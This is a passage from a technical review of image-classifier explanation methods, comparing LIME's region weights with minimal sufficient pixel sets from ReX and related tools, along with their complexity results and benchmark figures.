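Marking objects as units made little difference to whether the marked part was enough for the classifier to give the same answer, and Watershed did slightly better than SAM on this test. Marking whole objects did make a large difference to whether the unmarked part was enough. This may be because hiding only the toy dog's head leaves its body and legs visible, and they produce the same answer, while hiding the whole dog leaves nothing that does. DSEG-LIME's markings also scored higher on the paper's size measure, at 0.17 against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others, which may account for part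 of the gap.

The ratings are harder to interpret. People may prefer a neatly outlined object because it matches what they see, whether or not the network used all of it, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works. The same caution applies to *AttributionLab* (2023), which reports, based on looking at the maps, that SAM regions make LIME's maps less noisy and closer to human perception on two kinds of network.

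After DSEG-LIME finds the most important large regions, it can split them into the parts that SAM recognised, such as a car's doors and windscreen, and run LIME again. The second run can show which part has the largest weight, but the new weights are still averages, so redundant parts will still get positive weights.

A general-purpose segmentation model may not recognise the relevant structures in specialist images. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that automatic regions worked badly on medical images, noisy images and partly covered objects, so it lets the user draw regions by hand. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues used the network's gradients to draw region boundaries that separate pixels that matter to the network's output from pixels that don't. When they deleted pixels in LIME's order of importance, the average score of a VGG16 network was 0.107 with ordinary SLIC regions and 0.082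 with gradient-based ones, where lower is better. Gradient-based regions are closer to what the network uses, but drawing them requires access to its internals.

### How much of an object LIME covers

Few direct measurements exist, and they don't show LIME regularly covering whole objects. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) compared LIME's top 20 regions with object outlines in 512 ImageNet photographs. With a grey baseline, the average Jaccard index was 0.23 for Quickshift regions, 0.17 for SLIC and 0.11 for small squares. A black baseline gave lower figures. The paper's own masking method, which works inside the network and limits processing to the visible part of the image, raised the Quickshift figure to 0.27.

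Showing only the top 20 regions explains some of this. The square grid had 196 squares, so the top 20 cover about a tenth of the picture. If an object fills 40% of the picture, the index cannot exceed about 0.25, even when every marked square lies on the object. The unmarked regions also contained a good deal of evidence, since with Quickshift and a grey baseline the network still classified 35% of the photographs correctly after the top 20 regions were removed.

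Hartley and colleagues tested whether explanations could locate the labelled box around an object, and counted an overlap of more than half as correct. LIME failed on 51% to 55% of ImageNet's validation images, depending on the network and the threshold. A map that always marked the centre of the image failed on about 48%.

The medical evidence is similar. *SHAMSUL* (2023) compares LIME with experts' outlines on chest X-rays. The best single overlap was 0.38 for lung opacity and 0.48 for support devices. On the X-rays where the network was most confident, the overlaps were only 0.16 and 0.25.

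The most direct test would be to measure the share of an object's pixels that have positive weights, which none of these figures does. The Jaccard index falls both when an explanation misses part of the object and when it includes background. An explanation scores 0.5 if it marks only half the object, or if it marks the whole object plus an equal area of background. A low overlap is also not necessarily a mistake. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) points out that an explanation should cover only the parts relevant to the classifier, such as a face instead of the whole body. Hartley and colleagues think LIME did well on a set of dog photographs because its regions often matched the dog's head.

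The calculations show why redundant parts of an object get positive weights, but in the measurements, the top few regions that most users see often cover much less than the whole object.

### When LIME leaves out the object or marks something else

LIME can miss plain surfaces because its default baseline fills each hidden patch with the patch's mean colour. If a black dog's flank is nearly a single shade, hiding it barely changes the image, so the flank gets a weight close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Textured parts such as the face change much more when hidden and are more likely to get large weights.

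Outlines can survive masking too. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that when regions follow the edges of objects, filling each with its own mean colour keeps those edges visible. Using a single colour for all hidden regions removes the edges between them, but the boundary between hidden and visible regions remains. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that this boundary can reveal the class. Their network often correctly classified pictures in which a black patch of the same shape had replaced the sunglasses. LIME can therefore give an object-shaped region too small a weight, especially in variants that outline objects precisely.

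LIME can also mark a different object. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, LIME with a grey or black baseline gave parts of the cat positive weights for "Bernese mountain dog" and parts of the dog negative ones. Most of this effect disappeared when they used their own masking method, which suggests that it came more from the baseline than from the network's use of the cat.

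If the network relies on the background, LIME should mark the background, as it did with the snow in the wolf-and-husky test. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) describes a case where this flaw arose by accident. A network that identified electronic devices from pictures of their radio emissions did extremely well on its training data but poorly in use. The regions LIME ranked highest lay in the background instead of on the signal, which showed that the network had learned to recognise the wrong thing.

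## What makes a set of pixels sufficient and minimal

LIME gives each region of an image a number, but it does not test whether any group of regions would be enough for the classification. Sufficiency-based methods do test this, but their definitions of sufficiency differ, mainly in what the rest of the image may look like during the test. A set of pixels that is sufficient under a lenient definition can therefore fail a stricter one.

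### Enough against one baseline

The easiest test takes one run of the classifier. Keep the pixels in a set S, replace all the others with the baseline, and submit the result. S is sufficient if

class(S from the picture, baseline elsewhere) = class(whole picture).

Chockler and colleagues call S a *single-context explanation* if S passes this test and no smaller part of S does. The "context" is the state of the pixels outside S, which here are all masked.

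The toy classifier outputs "dog" for 10 of the 16 possible sets of visible regions, so those 10 sets are sufficient. Only {head} and {body, legs} are minimal. The other eight each contain at least one of these two sets, plus regions that could be removed without changing the output.

The test depends only on which class scores highest, not on how high that score is. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network gave "washbasin" a score of 0.6 for the photograph and 0.04 for the sufficient set. A score of 0.04 can still be the highest because hundreds of classes share the total. To exclude such low scores, Kelly and Chockler also define sets that must keep both the class and a chosen share of its original score.

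*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses only the score, looking for a minimal set of regions that keeps at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. This rule doesn't always preserve the class. The "electric guitar" score of 0.32 would only have to stay above 0.29, and another class could score higher than that on the masked copy. The class is certain to remain the top prediction only if its original score is above about 0.56, because 90% of that is more than half the total.

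A classifier assigns a class even to a blank picture. If the fully masked picture already gets the predicted class, no pixels are needed and the only minimal sufficient set is the empty one. Chockler and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. Empty explanations should be rare with 1,000 classes but are unavoidable with two. For example, if a brain-scan classifier labels a blank picture "no tumour", then every scan it labels "no tumour" has an empty explanation when that picture is the baseline.

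Requiring a minimum score can rule out the empty set. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, found that solid-colour pictures got nearly equal scores in every class, so even a modest threshold would be enough. A threshold would not have helped with the networks that Picard and colleagues tested, which often classified blank pictures confidently.

### Enough when more of the picture is visible

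A classifier is *monotonic* if uncovering more of the picture never undoes the predicted class. If a dog's head is enough for such a classifier to predict "dog", then the head and part of the body are enough too. The toy classifier is monotonic, but real image classifiers generally are not.

The clearest example is Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph. ResNet50 gave the whole photograph a score of 0.46 for "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 of its pixels to a small sufficient set changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives 10 in a caption and 20 in the text.) The answer can change even if the score for "ladybug" doesn't fall, as long as the added pixels raise the score for "eft" above it.

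Kelly and Chockler therefore describe a stronger condition: with S visible, the classifier must give the same class for every combination of visible and masked pixels outside S. The small ladybug set fails this condition. In the toy example, {head} passes because all eight combinations of the other three regions give "dog", and {body, legs} passes because all four combinations of the other two do.

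A set that meets this condition also passes the single-baseline test, since masking everything else is one of the combinations. It therefore contains at least one minimal set for that test, and may be much larger than that set. A lemma in Kelly and Chockler's paper reverses the inclusion, apparently by mistake.

Checking every combination is rarely possible. If a photograph has 60 regions and S contains 5 of them, the other 55 allow about 3.6 × 10^16 combinations, which would take more than a million years to check at 1,000 pictures a second. Checking a random sample can show that a set fails but cannot prove that it passes.

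Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, check a single path through these combinations. Their method gives the user a sequence of shrinking explanations, from the whole picture to a small sufficient set, each of which must keep the class. They designed it partly because a very small sufficient set may have no slightly larger neighbour that is also sufficient. Producing the sequence takes a few extra runs, and the class may still change on other paths.

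### Enough whatever the other pixels are

A user can also choose a list of backgrounds, such as black, grey and a photograph of a beach, and require the classifier to assign the same class when S is placed on each of them. This follows Chockler and Halpern, who define explanations relative to a chosen set of contexts. Checking a short list takes little compute, and the user knows exactly which backgrounds the check covers.

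Logic-based methods extend the list to every possible picture. An *abductive explanation*, also called a prime-implicant explanation, is a minimal set S of pixels such that every possible picture that matches the original on S gets the same class. Kelly and Chockler prove that their causal definition is equivalent to this one when the list contains every possible picture.

The guarantee is probably too strong to be useful for photographs. Suppose S is a patch of a dog's face. The rest of the frame could contain a large cat, and a classifier that outputs one class may well output "cat". S would have to grow until no other object that fits in the remaining space could change the output. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report the common criticism that such sets can become too large to be informative. Chockler and colleagues also consider these sets much less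 intuitive for images than single-baseline explanations.

A limited version of sufficiency allows only small changes. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a set *robust* if the class stays the same under every change to the other pixels that keeps the picture within a fixed distance of the original. If that distance is small, the network may give every picture in range the same class, and then even the empty set is robust. A robust set shows which pixels would have to be protected from slight changes to keep the class the same, but it may reveal little about what the network needs to recognise a dog.

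Trying every possible picture is infeasible, since even 100 greyscale pixels with 256 brightness levels each can be filled in 256^100 ways. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, instead use a *verifier*, a program that takes a full description of the network and either finds an input that meets given conditions or proves that none exists. It searches for an input that matches the original on S but gets a different class. If there is none, S is sufficient. The method requires access to the network's internals, and they tested it on classifiers of digits and clothing, whose images are much simpler than ordinary photographs.

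The difficulty lies partly in the problem itself. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that checking a single set S against every input is *co-NP-complete* for multilayer neural networks. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is one picture that matches S but gets another class. A "yes" answer may have no short proof. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and nobody knows an efficient method that solves them in every case, though particular networks may still be easy to check.

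### Enough most of the time

The probabilistic version tolerates some failures. S is sufficient if

probability(same class, with S kept and the rest filled at random) ≥ t,

where the user chooses the threshold t and the distribution of random fillings. The explanation method Anchors uses a version of this idea.

In the toy example, suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each region outside S is visible.

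| Regions kept visible | Probability of "dog" |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.625 |
| body | 0.75 |
| legs | 0.75 |
| body and legs | 1 |
| head | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.6, the empty set is sufficient. At 0.7, the body alone is sufficient, although the classifier does not output "dog" when everything else is masked. Above 0.75, the minimal sets are again {head} and {body, legs}.

The choice of distribution matters at least as much. Chockler and Halpern consider a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". If the distribution reflects the general population, almost every scan is labelled "no tumour", so keeping a single pixel fixed will usually preserve that label. The pixel is technically an explanation, but it gives a doctor no reason to believe the label. They suggest using a distribution based on patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, with a threshold very close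 to 1. The explanation must then include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

Sampling is a practical way to check this version approximately. If the class stays the same in 95 of 100 random fillings, the estimated probability is 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.02. This estimate applies only to the chosen distribution of fillings.

### Minimal and smallest

A sufficient set is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient set has fewer elements. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set need not be smallest. For the toy dog, {head} and {body, legs} are both minimal, but only {head} is smallest because it has one region instead of two. If we counted pixels instead of regions, {body, legs} could be the smaller set, for example in a close-up where the head fills most of the frame.

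Bassan and Katz give a similar example with a small neural network that has three binary inputs, all equal to 1 in the case being explained. Fixing the first two inputs determines the class whatever the third is, but fixing either one alone does not, so the pair is minimal. Fixing only the third input also determines the class, so the smallest sufficient set has one element.

They find minimal sets by starting with all the inputs fixed and trying to let them vary one at a time, with one verifier query for each. Depending on the order, the resulting set can be larger than the smallest sufficient set. To bound how much larger it can be, they also look for single inputs and pairs of inputs that can change the class when altered. Every sufficient set must contain all of those single inputs and at least one input from each pair, which gives a lower bound on its size. If the search finds a set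 of seven inputs and the lower bound is five, the set is at most 1.4 times the smallest possible size.

Dropping elements one at a time finds a minimal abductive explanation because adding pixels to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. This method can fail with a single baseline and a non-monotonic classifier. Suppose the classifier predicts the class when regions A, B and C are all visible and when only A is visible, but for no other combination. Removing any one region from the full set changes the prediction, so the set looks minimal if we test only single removals, even though removing B and C together would preserve the prediction.

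Confirming that a set is minimal may therefore require checking that none of its smaller subsets is sufficient, and a set of just 20 pixels has more than a million of them. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete. Testing sufficiency takes one run of the classifier, so the difficulty comes entirely from testing minimality. Their proof turns any logical formula into a small artificial classifier for which the whole input is a minimal sufficient set exactly when no assignment of values to the formula's variables makes it true. An efficient test of minimality would therefore also efficiently decide whether a formula can be true, which is a famously hard problem in logic. The check is easy for a monotonic classifier, because it only requires masking each element of the set in turn.

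Kelly and Chockler state the same co-NP-completeness result for sets tested on several backgrounds, for abductive explanations, and for the necessary and complete sets they also define. Part of their argument assumes that a computer can quickly check a smaller set against all the backgrounds. This is true for a short list of backgrounds but doubtful for abductive explanations, where the backgrounds are every possible input and checking one set is already co-NP-complete. Abductive explanations may therefore be harder than the theorem implies.

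Finding a smallest set is a separate problem. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that for a common type of neural network it is NP-complete with one baseline. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for robust sets and NP^PP-hard for probabilistic sets, and most researchers believe these two versions are harder still.

Finding even an approximately smallest sufficient set can be hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur show that, for one baseline, guaranteeing a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero, where n is the number of pixels. The whole picture is always within a factor of n of the smallest non-empty sufficient set, so in the worst case no efficient method can guarantee a result much better than the whole picture, unless every NP problem has an efficient solution.

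Even finding a minimal probabilistic set is hard, because keeping another region can lower the probability of keeping the class. Suppose a picture has two regions, A and B, and the predicted class changes only when A alone is visible. If a fair coin toss decides whether each unfixed region is shown, the probability of keeping the class is 0.75 when neither region is fixed and 0.5 when A is fixed as visible. Bassan, Huang and Katz report an earlier result that finding a minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard even for decision trees, although finding a minimal non-probabilistic set is easy for decision trees.

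These results explain why practical tools approximate. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), the output of ReX, Chockler and colleagues' search program, is guaranteed to be sufficient against the given baseline but is only approximately minimal, so it can include unnecessary pixels.

### What happens when the baseline changes

Image classifiers usually have no natural baseline like the "mask" symbol that stands in for missing words when some language models are trained. By default, ReX sets hidden pixels to 0 after converting the picture to the network's number scale, where 0 is not necessarily black. Two tools that both "mask with zero" may therefore use different colours.

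Chanchal and colleagues show how much the choice of masking value can matter. They searched for sufficient sets in a photograph of an ibex, a wild mountain goat, using four masking values and the EfficientNet-V2 network. The network classified all four sets as "ibex", though none contained any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus.

The averages are less extreme than these individual cases. Chanchal and colleagues compared sets from different masking values using the DICE score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. Two sets of equal size with those scores would share 56% to 78% of their pixels. No masking value was consistently best across networks and datasets.

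Their own method switches off the parts of the network that respond to hidden pixels, instead of masking the picture. It found sets that overlapped much less with the others, and its ibex and platypus sets did include part of the animal. But the method needs access to the network's internals, and the current version works only for convolutional networks.

They also pasted sufficient sets onto 100 new backgrounds and measured how often the network still predicted the original class. Sets from their method generally did better than sets from masking, but on photographs of other classes they produced the original class only about 20% of the time, even when the search had required them to keep 90% of the original score. Passing the single-baseline test is therefore weak evidence that a set would be enough in another setting. The ibex sets are still sufficient as defined, and repeating the test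 with the same network and masking value will give "ibex" again.

### Pertinent positives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the related notion of *pertinent positives*, the parts of an input that should be "minimally and sufficiently present" to justify its class. The paper pairs them with pertinent negatives, which must be absent.

The method does not switch pixels on and off. It looks for a new picture q in which no pixel is brighter than in the original. As Luss and Dhurandhar set out the calculation, it minimises

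c × gap(q) + β × Σ|qᵢ| + α × Σqᵢ²,

with each qᵢ between 0 and the original brightness of pixel i. The gap is the highest score of any rival class minus the score of the original class. It stops falling once the original class leads by a chosen margin, so the method gains nothing from a larger lead. The sum weighted by β pushes most pixels to zero, and the one weighted by α discourages large values.

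A pertinent positive can thus contain a pixel at a third of its original brightness, whereas a minimal sufficient set either keeps each pixel unchanged or masks it completely. The sum also measures total brightness, not the number of pixels. Because the calculation trades sufficiency against sparseness, a user should run the resulting picture through the classifier to check that it still gets the same class. The calculation doesn't guarantee minimality either, and Luss and Dhurandhar found that a stronger penalty on brightness sometimes produced a denser explanation.

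Pertinent positives use zero as their baseline. This suits handwritten digits, which are usually white strokes on black, because removing a stroke leaves ordinary background. But in a photograph of a black beetle on white paper, completely black pixels are already zero, so they cannot appear in a pertinent positive even if the network relies on them. Luss and Dhurandhar use an extended version for colour images.

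They also object that pertinent positives are often too sparse for people to interpret. A classifier assigns a class even to a blank image, so a few odd-looking pixels may be enough to change the prediction, but this doesn't show that the model is unreliable on normal pictures. The objection applies equally to very small sufficient sets.

### A tested set and an estimated weight

A single run of the classifier can confirm that a whole set of pixels is sufficient for a given baseline, whereas a LIME weight is an estimate for one region. ReX and LIME both query the real classifier, but Chockler and colleagues point out that ReX also tests its final explanation on the classifier, while LIME takes its explanation from the surrogate. The surrogate's prediction can be very inaccurate, as it was for the toy dog's body and legs.

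If the classifier is deterministic, the test result has no sampling error, because the same set with the same baseline gets the same class every time. A search that involves random choices may still find a different set on its next run.

A sufficient set does not rank its members. The set {body, legs} is sufficient, but that does not show whether the body matters more than the legs. A user also cannot call a region relevant or irrelevant from one set, since the body belongs to one minimal set and not to the other. LIME's weights do let users compare regions.

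A user can find a smallest sufficient set for a linear classifier from its weights alone. A single perceptron, for example, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that if a perceptron's k most important features are not sufficient, no other set of k features is. For a neural network, ranking features by importance can only suggest candidate sets, and the user still has to test whether each one is sufficient.

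## How small sufficient sets are found and how they compare with LIME

An exact search for a minimal sufficient set is not feasible on an ordinary photograph, so practical programs estimate which pixels matter and then test sets of them on the classifier. ReX first ranks the pixels by running the classifier on masked copies of the picture, then uncovers pixels in ranked order until the classifier predicts the original class again. This second stage can use a ranking from any source, including LIME, and the largest comparisons of the two methods rely on this.

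### How ReX ranks the pixels

With the default settings that Chockler and colleagues describe, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangular parts.
2. Mask the parts in every combination and submit each copy to the classifier. Four parts have 15 combinations that leave something visible, and one of those is the untouched picture, so 14 queries are enough.
3. Use the answers to give each part a *responsibility*: one divided by the number of parts in the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does.
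4. Take the smallest combination that was enough for the class, divide its parts into four again, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Stop when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. Do all of this for 20 random divisions and average the results for each pixel.
6. Starting from a fully masked picture, uncover pixels from the highest responsibility to the lowest until the classifier returns the original class.

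Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, give a simple illustration of responsibility. A part that is enough on its own gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each of them gets 1/5. If ReX happened to divide the toy dog picture into its four regions, the head would get 1, the body and legs 1/2 each, and the background 0. (The pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues' paper counts masked parts instead, which doesn't match their own worked examples.)

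Some parts of an image are sufficient only together. The dog's body alone never produces "dog", so ReX leaves the legs visible while it divides the body, then leaves the body visible while it divides the legs.

Before averaging, ReX divides each part's responsibility equally among that part's pixels. A 100-pixel part with a responsibility of 1 adds 0.01 to each of its pixels, while a 10,000-pixel part with the same responsibility adds 0.0001. Small parts that are sufficient on their own therefore rank highest.

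A single random division may not show which part of the picture matters most. If the decisive detail lies in the centre, where the four parts meet, all four may get the same responsibility, and ReX has to start again with another division. The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important parts. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption could fail, especially on images altered to fool a classifier, but they report no such failures in practice.

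The number of queries provably grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, and in practice it is much smaller. If each round keeps one part in four, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels shrinks to fewer than 10 pixels in seven rounds. Seven rounds of 14 queries, repeated for 20 divisions, take 1,960 queries, which is close to the average of about 2,000 that Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) mention in *MRxaI*. LIME's own library queries the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of the picture by default.

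The last step only adds pixels, so the result can include some that aren't needed for the classification. If a noisy ranking put the toy dog's body above its head, ReX would return both, although the head alone is enough.

Saving queries can make the result less useful. Kelly and colleagues built a faster version for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. It discards the rest of an object as soon as it finds one sufficient combination of parts. With the YOLO detector, this cut the average number of queries for pictures with ten objects from 2,071 to 271. But for one object labeled "person", the program returned only a foot, although the whole body was in the picture.

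### Two tyres on a bus

Chockler and colleagues illustrate the search with a photograph that ResNet50 classifies as "bus", even though a person hides the middle of the vehicle. After one random division, the responsibility map is crude. With more divisions, two peaks appear, one on each side of the person, and after 100 the peak around the rear tyre is clearly higher.

They extracted two different sufficient sets from the ranking after 30 divisions. One is the rear tyre alone. The other is the front tyre plus a very small rectangle of the rear one, so they infer that the front tyre is not enough by itself. Someone looking at the photograph would probably treat the two tyres as equally good evidence of a bus, and positive LIME weights on both tyres would not reveal the difference.

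### Other ways to search

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start from the whole image and repeatedly mask the pixel whose loss lowers the score least, until no pixels are visible. They then restore pixels in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. They keep masking after the score first drops below the threshold because a smaller set of pixels sometimes brings it back up to that level.

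Unlike ReX, their method guarantees that removing any single pixel from the result would drop the score below the threshold. However, masking a 224 × 224 image one pixel at a time takes about 1.3 billion queries, so the method is better suited to small images or coarse units.

Other researchers use coarse units from the start. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) divides the image into a low-resolution grid, such as 7 × 7 patches, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* uses SLIC regions. Both use beam search, which extends a limited number of promising combinations at each step. The coarse grid makes it harder for the search to find scattered pixels that influence the network without resembling anything. However, a search over patches cannot remove unnecessary pixels inside a patch, as *I Am Big, You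 Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out.

A user with access to gradients can adjust all the pixels at once. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) give each pixel a visibility between 0 and 1 and optimise the whole mask over 2,000 steps. The optimisation favours masks that keep the network's output close to the original while showing as little of the image as possible. Blurred and distorted versions of the same picture fill the hidden parts. Most pixels end up almost fully visible or almost fully hidden. The method is designed to preserve a numerical output and does not directly test whether the class still ranks first.

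Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient set along with each classification, so their method can't explain a network that somebody else has already trained. In their ImageNet example, Anchors gave a larger set than theirs, and the set from Carter and colleagues' method failed the sufficiency test.

### How much of the picture each ranking needs

The largest comparison between LIME and ReX is in Chockler and colleagues' 2026 paper, which covers nine explanation tools, three networks and four image collections. One collection is a reduced ImageNet validation set of about 4,000 photographs. Two others, VOC and ECSSD, include human-drawn outlines of objects. Chockler and colleagues made the fourth by pasting black patches onto ImageNet photographs where the patches did not change the class.

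Two of the networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, are convolutional, which means they scan a picture with small filters. The third is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and processes them in relation to one another. The table gives the average share of the picture that had to be visible for the network to predict the class again.

| Network and ranking | ImageNet | VOC | ECSSD | ImageNet with patches |
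| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, LIME | 6.5% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| ResNet50, ReX | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| ViT, LIME | 22.5% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| ViT, ReX | 16.9% | 22.1% | 20.1% | 14.0% |
| ConvNeXt, LIME | 4.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| ConvNeXt, ReX | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

LIME's ranking needed 1.2 to 2.6 times as many pixels as ReX's across the 12 comparisons. The paper's introduction gives the average size of ReX's sets as 3% to 5%, but this holds only for the two convolutional networks.

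The gap between LIME and ReX on a typical photograph is probably smaller than the gap between their averages. For ResNet50 on VOC, LIME's mean is 11% and its standard deviation is 16 percentage points, so a minority of photographs must have needed very large areas. ReX's results varied much less, and its median was also lower than LIME's.

Kelly and Chockler found a larger gap when they averaged over ResNet50, MobileNet and the transformer Swin on three image collections. ReX's ranking needed 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, while LIME's needed about 7,037, or 14%.

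The gap almost disappeared when the sets had to meet stricter requirements: each set had to give the class with the same score as the whole photograph, and masking it had to change the class. Such sets took up about 53% of the photograph with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's. This suggests that the rankings differ mainly in which pixels come first.

### Why these figures do not measure LIME's picture

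LIME does not look for a sufficient set, so both papers derived one from its output by uncovering pixels in order of their LIME weights, as in the last step of ReX. The percentages therefore measure how much of LIME's ranking must be uncovered before the classifier gives the original class again.

They do not measure LIME's default picture of the top five regions. On the toy dog, LIME and ReX both rank the head first, so this test would give them the same area, even though LIME's picture shows the whole dog.

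Some of ReX's advantage may come from using finer units than LIME's. If LIME divides a photograph into 60 equal regions, each covers about 1.7% of the image. ReX's sufficient sets for ResNet50 on ImageNet cover 3.3% of the image on average, which is the area of two such regions.

The test also favours ReX by design, because ReX builds its ranking from small sufficient sets and rankings do better on the test if they reach such a set quickly. The results are more even on insertion curves, which track the class score as pixels appear in ranked order, with a higher average being better. ReX did better in seven of the 12 comparisons, and LIME did better in five, including all four with the vision transformer.

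Deletion curves track the classifier's score as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and a faster fall usually counts as better. By this test, ReX also did better seven times and LIME five. Chockler and colleagues don't accept deletion curves as a measure of quality, because the score falls slowly when a picture contains several sufficient sets.

The tools' settings are another reason to treat the comparison with caution. Chockler and colleagues took LIME from Captum, a general explanation library, and ran every tool with its default settings. Kernel SHAP, from the same library, needed 67% of the picture for ResNet50 on ImageNet, which is little better than uncovering pixels at random. Chockler and colleagues suggest that SHAP may not suit images. But in Pihlgren and Främling's tests, SHAP did about as well as LIME when both used the same regions and masks, so the default settings may explain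 its poor result. LIME might also have done better with settings chosen for photographs.

### Human outlines and running times

Chockler and colleagues also measured what share of each sufficient set lay inside the human outline of the object.

| Network | ECSSD, LIME | ECSSD, ReX | VOC, LIME | VOC, ReX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
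| ConvNeXt | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

LIME is slightly ahead on ECSSD with all three networks. The paper's text gives 0.73 and 0.72 for the vision transformer, but those are its insertion scores. ReX's sets still include fewer pixels outside the object because they are smaller. For ResNet50 on ECSSD, these pixels make up roughly 1.6% of the picture for ReX and 3.5% for LIME.

The large gap on VOC is harder to interpret. With ResNet50, the share inside the outline was between a third and just over a half lower on VOC than on ECSSD for all eight other tools, while ReX's share rose slightly. Chockler and colleagues don't explain why only ReX's share didn't fall. A difference in how they matched outlines to ReX's sets could produce the same pattern, so the VOC result needs confirmation.

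With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's pixels fell outside the patch on the photographs with black patches, compared with 89% of LIME's. For Kernel SHAP's nearly random ranking, the figure was 92%, so LIME's pixels apparently fell on the patch slightly more often than chance.

Speed gives users little reason to prefer either method. On the same hardware, LIME and ReX each took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels, and ReX took about 6 seconds in total once it had extracted a sufficient set. Extraction takes longer when a tool's ranking needs more pixels to reach a sufficient set. Grad-CAM, which calculates importance from a network's internal values and gradients, ranked the pixels almost instantly but needed about 4 seconds in total. In Kelly and Chockler's experiments, ReX took about 6 seconds per image with ResNet50 and MobileNet and 16 with Swin.

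### Tests of the regions LIME itself selects

Blake and colleagues compared LIME's own selection of regions with a radiologist's outlines. They used 1,252 brain-scan slices in which a network had correctly detected a tumour, and gave LIME and ReX about the same number of masked copies. The average DICE score was 0.16 for LIME, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for ReX.

Chockler and colleagues attribute LIME's poor result to the segmentation, which divided the scans into regions without medical meaning. But the test measures agreement with a radiologist, not sufficiency. If one edge of a tumour were enough for the network to classify the scan, a perfect minimal sufficient set would cover only that edge and get a low score.

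All the comparisons so far come from the group that develops ReX, and independent evidence is scarce. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tests whether popular methods such as Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM find small sufficient sets in images. Knab and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, finding that most photographs kept their class when only the regions LIME marked were visible.

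Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They trained Inception-v3 networks on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and on 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flower. For each test photograph, they ran LIME with quickshift regions and 1,000 copies. They kept between 1 and 25 of the regions with the largest positive weights for the correct class, hid the rest, and had the same network classify the result.

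The network recognised 85% of cats from a single region and 95% from 25 regions. It often failed to recognise dogs when few regions were visible, and recognised 90% of them only with 25 regions, which covered about half the picture. The network had classified every cat and dog correctly from the full pictures.

Shah and Sheppard suggest that dogs are harder because dog breeds vary more than cat breeds. Alternatively, the network may tend to predict "cat" whenever most of the picture is hidden. With only two classes, that alone would make dogs look harder than cats. Testing the network on fully masked pictures would help separate the two explanations.

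The flower results were mixed. The network recognised 61% of daisies from one region, 84% from 25 regions and 97% from complete photographs. It recognised only 29% of dandelions from 25 regions, compared with 67% from complete photographs. For roses and sunflowers, it did better with 25 regions than with the whole picture, perhaps because masking removed misleading background.

A second experiment suggests that some failures came from the masking rather than from a lack of information. Shah and Sheppard trained new networks only on the regions LIME selected and tested them on complete photographs. With five regions per training picture, the new network reached an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 90% for both cats and dogs. A network trained on the same pictures without masking reached 97%. Five regions therefore contained much of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, even though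 the original network often misclassified dogs when given only those regions.

These results look much worse for LIME than the 6.5% in Chockler and colleagues' comparison, but the tests differed. Chockler and colleagues stopped uncovering each picture as soon as the network gave its original class again, while Shah and Sheppard used the same maximum number of regions for every picture. The networks also differed, and Inception networks need unusually large sufficient sets.

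### Some networks need more of the picture than others

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* used ReX to compare 15 networks from five architectures on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the range of averages for the three networks of each architecture, and their accuracy on the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Architecture | Average size of sufficient set | Accuracy |
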